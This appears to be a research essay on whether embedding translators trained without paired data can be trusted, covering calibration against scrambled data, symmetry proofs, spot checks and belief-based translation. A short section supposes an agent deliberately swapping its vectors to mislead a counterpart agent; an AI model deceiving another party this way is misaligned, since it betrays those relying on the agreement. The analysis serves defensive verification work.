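A translator trained without pairs may still depend on them indirectly. Artetxe and colleagues point out that some systems described as unsupervised use words spelled identically in both languages, similar strings, or a shared vocabulary of word fragments. Even languages with different scripts often share numerals, web addresses and foreign names. They argue that a shared writing system is a separate cross-lingual signal, because writing encodes a language and is not part of it. This signal is missing when only the two sets of vectors are available.

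Known pairs can also influence the design of a method. Artetxe and colleagues note that standard dictionaries for word translation have no separate validation set, so researchers presumably used the test words to guide development to some extent. They advise developing on one language pair and testing on others, which avoids this problem, but the best settings for one language pair may not suit another.

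A user with no known translation pairs can unknowingly benefit from MUSE's default settings, which came from researchers who had dictionaries. Hartmann and colleagues kept these defaults because they saw no reliable way to tune them without translations. When they did try other learning rates and batch sizes, the results got worse, so the defaults were already close to the best available.

This objection limits how far the published accuracies generalize, but it doesn't make them false. A translator trained without pairs did find the correspondence from the two sets of vectors, even if its designers had tested the method elsewhere. If a new pair of spaces resembles those used to develop the method, the existing settings and scores will probably still work. For an unknown language or a new kind of model, nobody has established that resemblance, and the internal scores can't establish it because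 researchers calibrated them on the familiar cases.

### Judging single terms

A translator's average accuracy is little help in judging whether it translated a particular word correctly. For that, a user needs a score that is higher for correct translations than for wrong ones from the same translator. Researchers can test such a score by grouping translations by score and comparing the share of correct ones in each group. *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* runs a test of this kind on embeddings from Mistral and OpenAI models. It groups proposed matches by how close they are to the known pairs that supported them, then compares the share of correct matches in each group with the method's average confidence. Researchers could run the same test on translators trained without pairs, using known pairs only for evaluation.

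*Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tests how well a low CSLS similarity identifies words with no counterpart. The researchers used Korean and English emotion adjectives, including 19 Korean and 27 English words with no single-word equivalent in the other language. They took each word's embedding from a sentence meaning "I am X", using language models trained on both Korean and English.

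Words without a counterpart were compared with ordinary words in 4,000 versions of the embedding space for each translation direction, varying the model, the layer, the alignment and the words used for fitting. The words without a counterpart tended to have lower similarities in 94% of the versions for Korean and 97% for English. The direction of the effect is therefore very consistent, at least for these words and models.

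To flag individual words, the researchers trained a classifier on the similarities from 20 of the configurations. They measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen gap word a higher gap score than a randomly chosen ordinary word, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The AUC was 0.81 for Korean and 0.76 for English. At the recommended threshold, the classifier found 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones.

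It must also have flagged many ordinary words. Let f be the share of ordinary Korean words that it flags at this threshold. Any looser threshold finds at least as many gap words, so

AUC ≥ (18/19) · (1 − f)

An AUC of 0.81 implies that the classifier wrongly flagged at least about 14% of the ordinary Korean words, or roughly 30 of 209. At most about three in eight flagged Korean words were therefore real gaps. The same calculation for English gives a maximum of about one in three. The researchers propose using the classifier to shorten the list that bilingual experts have to check, and it seems well suited to that.

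It missed two gap words. One was the English word "lovesick", perhaps because the models split it into parts with familiar meanings. The other was a Korean word that can mean "enraged" or "in one's glory", only one of which lacks an English equivalent. A single vector for such a word can be very similar to a good translation of one meaning even though the other meaning has none.

The study does not test translation without pairs, because the language models had already learned from both languages, the researchers used known translations to choose the best embeddings, and they trained the classifier on words already labelled as gaps. Its best results came from the models' original spaces, without added alignment. With two separately trained models, a bad translator could also lower the similarities.

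The researchers measured similarity instead of top-1 accuracy partly because accuracy is generally low in such spaces, especially between distant languages. A word can therefore appear to have a counterpart even when its nearest neighbour is the wrong word.

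## Whether an agent could confirm another agent's terms from these scores

Suppose agent A is about to make an agreement with agent B. B writes in its own codes, one for each of 1,000 terms. A has vectors for B's codes and for its own terms, and a translator between the two spaces, but no ground-truth pairs. One clause allows B to release a payment only after A *authorises* it, and the translator has matched *authorise* to one of B's codes. If that code means *approve*, B might pay as soon as A says it likes the plan. A has to decide whether to rely on this one match.

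### Reasons for confidence

The strongest reason to think agent A could confirm agent B's terms is that unpaired translation between text-embedding models now works very well. Dar's translators were nearly perfect for every pair of models tested, and even the rare failures were mild. If B's vectors come from a model of that kind, A has good odds of an accurate translation before it computes any score.

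A large vocabulary also helps. *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (Roads and Love, 2019) compared an embedding of everyday concepts built from text with another built from labelled images. One-to-one mappings between the two were scored by how well the similarities in one space matched those in the other. With up to 10,000 random mappings at each level of accuracy, the Spearman correlation between score and accuracy was 0.16 for 10 concepts, 0.67 for 30, 0.96 for 100 and 0.98 for 300. With 1,000 terms, a mostly wrong mapping should therefore score visibly worse than a mostly right one. The evidence is somewhat weaker than these figures suggest, because a training algorithm searches for high scores instead of choosing mappings at random, so it is more likely to end at one of the few wrong mappings that score well.

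Exact ambiguity is also unusual. Syrota and colleagues assume that both models share a distance measure, and prove that two different maps can both fit perfectly only if the data have a symmetry. An arbitrarily small change to the distribution can remove every symmetry. They also prove that if both models embed the same randomly sampled items, the best matching is almost surely the right one, even when the distribution is symmetric.

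Internal scores can also be good for picking the best run. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, matched images to texts without pairs. Selecting by the method's own objective gave the best of five seeds in all six cases where their theory predicted that the geometries would agree. But the correct match ranked first for only 13.5 to 36.2% of items, so A could pick the best translator and still mismatch most items.

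### Calibrating a score against scrambled data

A raw score is hard to interpret because unrelated data rarely score zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows this for several measures of similarity between two spaces. One measure is the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both spaces. For n items in unrelated spaces, its expected value is k/(n − 1), so with k = 10 it is 10% for 101 items and 1% for 1,001.

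A can estimate the chance level for its own score by running its whole procedure on data that contain no correspondence to find:

1. A fixes the training method, the score, the number of seeds and the rule for choosing among them. It runs this procedure on the real vectors and records the score of the chosen translator, T.
2. It makes a scrambled copy of B's vectors by shuffling the values of each coordinate among the 1,000 codes, with a separate shuffle for every coordinate. Each coordinate keeps the same set of values, but the similarities between codes no longer mean anything.
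3. It runs the same procedure on its own vectors and the scrambled copy, and records the score of the translator that the procedure chooses.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has scores from K scrambled copies.
5. It computes p = (1 + the number of scrambled scores that are at least T) / (K + 1).

If none of 99 scrambled copies scores as high as the real data, p is 0.01. If each run takes as long as one of Dar's, the 99 runs take less than 17 hours on an ordinary CPU. With vec2vec, they would take at least 99 days on a GPU.

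Step 3 has to include the choice among seeds. If a single run on scrambled data beats a threshold 5% of the time, the best of 20 independent runs beats it 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), so comparing A's best run with single scrambled runs would make a chance result look convincing. Gröger and colleagues found this effect when they compared every layer of one model with every layer of another and kept the highest similarity. Deeper models looked more alike, even on random noise, because there were more pairs of layers to choose from. To fix this, they had to calibrate the maximum rather than each pair of layers separately. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also repeats the selection inside every shuffle.

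Calibration can change a conclusion. One measure of similarity between image and language models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before calibration and 0.45 after. When similarity was measured by the overlap of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

Gröger and colleagues break known pairs by reordering the items in one space. A can't use this shuffle because an unpaired method ignores the order of the items, so A would end up with the same data. Shuffling the values within each coordinate separately avoids this problem. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) uses that shuffle on gene embeddings.

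The test would detect a translator that always returns B's mean vector. Shuffling the values within each coordinate leaves the mean unchanged, so this translator scores about as well on the scrambled copies as on the real data. More generally, a small p-value means that the procedure rarely gets such a high score from vectors whose coordinates vary independently.

These scrambled copies are too easy to beat, like the shuffled similarities suggested earlier for structural scores. B's vectors could beat them just because both real spaces are clustered, even if the clusters concern different subjects. The gene study treats the coordinate shuffle as its weakest control and describes the choice of control as one of its most consequential decisions. A could run a harder test by replacing the scrambled copies with real vectors from a similar model for an unrelated vocabulary.

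Even a good comparison rules out only chance as an explanation for the score. A translator that gets 998 terms right and swaps the other two would also have a p-value of 0.01. The p-value is neither the probability that the translator is wrong nor the share of terms it gets wrong.

### Relabellings that leave every score unchanged

Let y₁, …, yₘ be B's vectors. Let σ be a relabelling, which gives each of B's terms the vector of another, and suppose that it preserves all dot products:

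y_σ(i) · y_σ(j) = yᵢ · yⱼ for all i and j

For vectors of length 1, this means that it preserves all cosine similarities. Some orthogonal matrix Q then carries out the relabelling, so that Qyᵢ = y_σ(i) for every i. To prove this, define Q on weighted sums of B's vectors by

Q(Σᵢ cᵢyᵢ) = Σᵢ cᵢy_σ(i)

The squared length of the right-hand side is Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼ y_σ(i)·y_σ(j). By assumption this equals Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼ yᵢ·yⱼ, the squared length of the original sum, so Q preserves lengths. Q also gives each vector a single image, because if two weighted sums are equal, their difference has length zero, so the difference between their images does too. Finally, let Q leave every vector orthogonal to all of B's vectors unchanged. Q is then a length-preserving linear map on the whole space, so it is orthogonal.

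Now let X and Y be the two sets of vectors, F the forward translator and G the backward one. Consider any score s(X, Y, F, G) that depends on the target space only through distances, dot products or cosines. Rotating the target vectors and the translators together changes none of these, so

s(X, QY, QF, GQᵀ) = s(X, Y, F, G)

Here QF means translating with F and then applying Q. But Q only rearranges B's vectors, so QY and Y are the same set. Therefore

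s(X, Y, QF, GQᵀ) = s(X, Y, F, G)

The translators F and QF have the same score, although they give different translations for every term that σ moves. This is true for nearest-target cosine, structural scores, modularity and round trips. Round trips also fail to detect many other relabellings. A search for disagreement could reveal that QF exists, but not which of the two is right. If A knows how often B uses each code, the relabelling must also preserve those frequencies. The proof doesn't apply to scores based on the order of messages, because they use more than the two sets of vectors.

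More computation doesn't help either. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, matched nine hues spaced evenly around a colour wheel, where turning the wheel by one step preserves every distance. Raising the number of restarts from 5 to 320 only reduced the average displacement of the matches from 0.638 to 0.623. When they instead used people's judgements of how similar nine colours look, which are not symmetrical, the same increase raised the rate of perfect recovery from 62% to 100%.

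Near-symmetries are a bigger practical problem than exact ones. A slight asymmetry makes the right map score only slightly better than the wrong one, and sampling noise or an imperfect search can hide the difference. Syrota and colleagues met this problem when they aligned pairs of image models on photographs of faces, using different photographs for each model. Flipping every photograph from left to right hardly changes the distribution of faces. Their method succeeded in 28 of 35 attempts. In all seven failed attempts, the mirror image ranked first for 87 to 99% of faces and the true match for at most 11%.

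A mirror-image map would very likely pass the calibration test, because scrambled vectors would align much worse. The vocabulary of an agreement may contain similar reflections. The words in the pairs *buyer* and *seller*, *pay* and *receive*, and *creditor* and *debtor* have nearly parallel relations to many other terms, so a translator could swap the words within all three pairs at once with little effect on the scores.

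Training may also make spaces more symmetrical. Syrota and colleagues point out that common losses for embedding models push vectors towards an even spread over a sphere, which looks the same after any rotation. But Dar found that real text embeddings stay uneven enough to align.

### One wrong term among a thousand

Suppose A's translator sends all 1,000 terms exactly to their true counterparts, except that it swaps *approve* and *authorise*, whose vectors have a cosine of 0.95. The mean cosine to the true counterparts is then

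(998 × 1 + 2 × 0.95) / 1,000 = 0.9999

The swap lowers a perfect score by only 0.0001. A can't measure even this drop, because it has no true counterparts to compare with. The cosine to the nearest target stays at exactly 1, since each wrong translation still matches one of B's vectors.

The swap changes a structural score slightly. It affects only the similarities between the two swapped terms and the other 998. The distance between the *approve* and *authorise* vectors is √0.1, or about 0.32, so no similarity changes by more than that. The Gromov–Wasserstein cost, which averages squared differences over a million ordered pairs, therefore rises from 0 to at most 2 × 2 × 998 × 0.1 / 1,000,000, or about 0.0004.

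Roads and Love measured this effect on real concepts. Swapping two from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the structural score by 0.16% on average. Swapping two from different groups, such as a fruit and a musical instrument, lowered it by 1.31%. They also found wrong mappings that scored higher than the right one, because the two spaces did not have exactly the same structure.

Adding terms makes the problem worse if the new ones resemble those already there. Xu and Kanan compared sets of nine and 93 colours, using the same measure of colour difference. Every relabelling of the nine colours changed the distances by at least 0.0794 in relative terms, but the minimum was only 0.0025 for the 93, where some colours were almost identical. On the larger set, the algorithm never got every match right, even with 320 restarts, because it always swapped some pair of near-duplicates. Most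 of its errors were small, though, and would not matter for many purposes.

Before training any translator, A can check how much B's similarities would change if the code for *authorise* swapped places with each of its neighbours. If some swap changes nothing, the scores can't determine which code means *authorise*. A larger change is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out relabellings that move several terms at once.

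A translation can sometimes distinguish close synonyms. Suppose the translation of *authorise* has a cosine of 0.5 with the right vector, which is typical of Dar's results after centring. The vectors for *authorise* and *approve* have a cosine of 0.95, so the translation's average cosine with *approve* is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. If the translator's error points in a random direction in 768 dimensions, the translation is closer to *approve* than to *authorise* only about 0.5% of the time. If the error and the difference between the two terms both lie within the same 50 dimensions, this happens about a quarter of the time. Without pairs, A has no direct way to find out which case applies to its translator.

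B may also have no term for *authorise*, in which case the nearest code would be wrong however good the translator is. The lexical-gap classifier described earlier is meant to detect such gaps, but it raised many false alarms even after training on known ones.

### Thresholds and evidence from other models

In tests by Jha and colleagues, the same mean cosine went with very different accuracies across pairs of models and across kinds of text, so a score above which earlier translators were reliable may not be a dependable threshold for A. Calibration corrects for differences in the chance level but doesn't establish how much accuracy a given score above chance implies.

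A better approach is for A to train translators between several models for which it has pairs, keep the pairs out of training, and record how accurate the translations are at each score. A can use these records to set a threshold if B's model resembles the ones it tested.

Several models can also be checked against one another. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) fitted maps between seven image encoders and three text encoders, with five seeds for each combination. They counted a map as failed if, on average, more than 5% of the texts ranked ahead of an image's true caption. By that standard, 68 of the 105 maps failed. Yin and colleagues note that the fitting objective can be high even when the matches are wrong.

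They then combined the image encoders into one space and the text encoders into another. This required no image–caption pairs, because all the image encoders had embedded the same images and all the text encoders the same texts. For each of five seeds, they fitted a single map between the two combined spaces, and it aligned every pair of encoders each time. A could build its own combined space by embedding its terms with several models, but B would also have to supply vectors from several models.

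Yin and colleagues also propose a check on individual maps. For each pair of encoders, they take the 12 maps that involve neither encoder, average their match scores, and count how often the candidate map produces the same matches as the average. They report that this check detects failed maps on their image–caption data. It is stronger than comparing seeds because one model's quirks are less likely to recur in other models. But a near-symmetry in the subject matter, like that of mirrored faces, could cause the same error in all the maps.

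### Matching usage and matching reference

Even a perfect match between vectors would only show that A and B use their terms in the same pattern. Suppose A and B work for different companies, and each has a term for its own finance committee. Both terms appear near words like "budget", "vote" and "payment", so their vectors may match closely even though the terms refer to different committees. If the agreement requires the finance committee's consent, A and B could expect it from different committees.

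The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made a much more general argument in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say *gavagai* whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit", since one is present whenever the other is. The linguist could ask whether this *gavagai* is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and could adjust that translation to suit either reading. Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still be incompatible. This thesis, called the indeterminacy of translation, resembles the relabelling proof, in which changes to some terms cancel out changes to others.

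Roads and Love respond that a concept's place in a larger system gives it a distinctive signature. Rabbits, for example, are prey for other animals. Roads and Love's results support this for ordinary concepts, and their response is a good answer to the ambiguity of a single word. It doesn't answer Quine's stronger claim, which is about translation manuals that fit the whole system.

A can ignore an ambiguity in B's terms if the possible readings could never lead B to act differently. B would deliver the same rabbits under either reading of *gavagai*. But it matters which of the two finance committees is meant, because B would ask different people for consent. Vectors learned from past usage don't show which ambiguities could matter in a future case.

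### If B wants to mislead A

The argument so far assumes that B has not shaped its vectors to mislead A. Suppose B swaps the vectors for *approve* and *authorise* before handing them over. A receives the same set of vectors as before, so every internal score is unchanged, but its translator now picks the wrong code for both terms. B could also swap two unrelated terms, or rearrange all 1,000, without changing A's scores, so it doesn't need a symmetry to mislead A.

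### Random spot checks

The vectors leave open what B's code means, but A can settle this with any outside evidence that reveals the meaning without relying on the translator. For example, A can observe B using the code for an event that both agents can see.

Suppose a share p of the translations is wrong. If A checks n terms chosen at random, the chance that it finds no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, A needs this chance to be at most 5%:

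(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so A needs 59 checks without an error. For p = 1%, it is 298.1, so A needs 299. The formula applies to a very large vocabulary. With only 1,000 terms and no term checked twice, about 258 checks are enough for p = 1%. If A decides in advance to tolerate one error, it needs 93 checks instead of 59 for p = 5%.

An error rate just below 1% still allows nine wrong terms in 1,000. If an agreement depends on 20 terms, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰).

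These figures hold only if A chooses the terms at random. *Door* and *truck* would be easier to check than *authorise*, but a sample of easy terms is weak evidence about hard ones. Terms with close synonyms are probably mistranslated more often than average, so a critical term needs its own check.

For *authorise*, A should choose a case where the two candidate meanings give different answers, such as a plan that a manager likes but has no power to permit. If the two terms apply alike in 95% of ordinary cases, A would need to observe 59 random cases for a 95% chance of seeing one where they differ. One well-chosen case is enough if B understands it correctly and answers honestly. A dishonest B could prepare for checks that it can predict, so A should choose them only after B has committed to its codes.

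Confirmed terms can also improve the translator, since a few hundred known pairs made word translation without a large dictionary much more reliable. Syrota and colleagues prove that a map that preserves all distances needs only one more pair than the data has underlying dimensions, if the pairs are suitably placed. The data can have far fewer underlying dimensions than the vectors have entries.

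### Matching messages by the beliefs they cause

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, use evidence from the world instead of the geometry of two spaces. They trained artificial agents to play cooperative games by exchanging vectors, and translated these vectors into English and back. They had no paired messages, but they had records of what people said while playing the same games. A message and a phrase count as good translations of each other if they lead a listener to similar beliefs about the speaker's situation.

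Let x_a be what the speaker observes and x_b what the listener observes. A message z gives the listener the belief

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

This is a probability for each situation the speaker might be in. Andreas and colleagues calculate it with Bayes' rule from how often speakers send z in each situation. They then score a possible translation z′ by the average difference between the two beliefs:

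q(z, z′) = E[D_KL(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b))]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The average covers the contexts in which the messages are likely to occur. The best translation has the lowest q.

In this invented example, a crossing is equally likely to be clear or blocked. An agent sends a certain vector 90% of the time when the crossing is blocked and 10% of the time when it is clear, so a listener who receives it assigns a 90% probability to the crossing being blocked. That probability is 80% when a person says "stop" and 20% when a person says "go". The divergence is 0.04 for "stop" and 1.15 for "go", so the method translates the vector as "stop".

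Andreas and colleagues prove that a good score limits the harm from a wrong translation. In a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, a translation with q ≤ D lowers a rational listener's expected reward by at most √(2D), compared with hearing the original message in a language it knows. If D is 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1. If D is 0.5 or more, the bound is uninformative because it is at least 1, the largest loss possible. The bound also applies only to the average loss, so a rare misunderstanding could still do great harm.

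Correct beliefs and correct actions can require different translations. In an example from Andreas and colleagues, a listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the size of a shape. The speaker's language has a word for *hexagon*, while the listener's has words only for shapes with few sides and shapes with many. "Many" gives the listener the more accurate belief, but "few" leads it to pull the right lever. They choose accurate beliefs because they want people to understand what the agents mean. A would probably want both, and should not take successful cooperation in one task as proof that a translation is accurate.

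They tested the method on games about colours, birds and driving. In the driving game, two cars that can't see each other have to reach their goals without colliding. The human data came from nearly 400 games with more than 2,000 messages. To test whether translations led to correct beliefs, they gave a listener a translated message and two possible situations, and asked which one the speaker had been in, so guessing would be right half the time. In place of a human listener, they used a simple model that agreed with real people's judgements 77% of the time.

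| Speaker and listener | Random translation | Most likely phrase in the same situations | Belief matching | Speaker with the listener's own language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Agent to model human | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Belief matching was the only method that beat guessing, but listeners still did far worse with it than in their own language. When agents drove with translated messages from recorded human players, their average reward was 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with the most likely phrase and 1.35 with random translations. Agents that shared a language reached 1.93. Belief matching also did best in the two simpler games, and the listener scored slightly higher with English translations of the agents' colour messages than with human descriptions.

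These results are too weak for A to rely on a critical term in anything as complicated as the driving game. Besides the two sets of vectors, A would also have to know the situations in which B sends its codes and how often B sends each one. With that evidence, A could tell *buyer* from *seller* by watching who hands over the money. It could tell *approve* from *authorise* only if, in some of those situations, someone liked a plan without yet permitting it.
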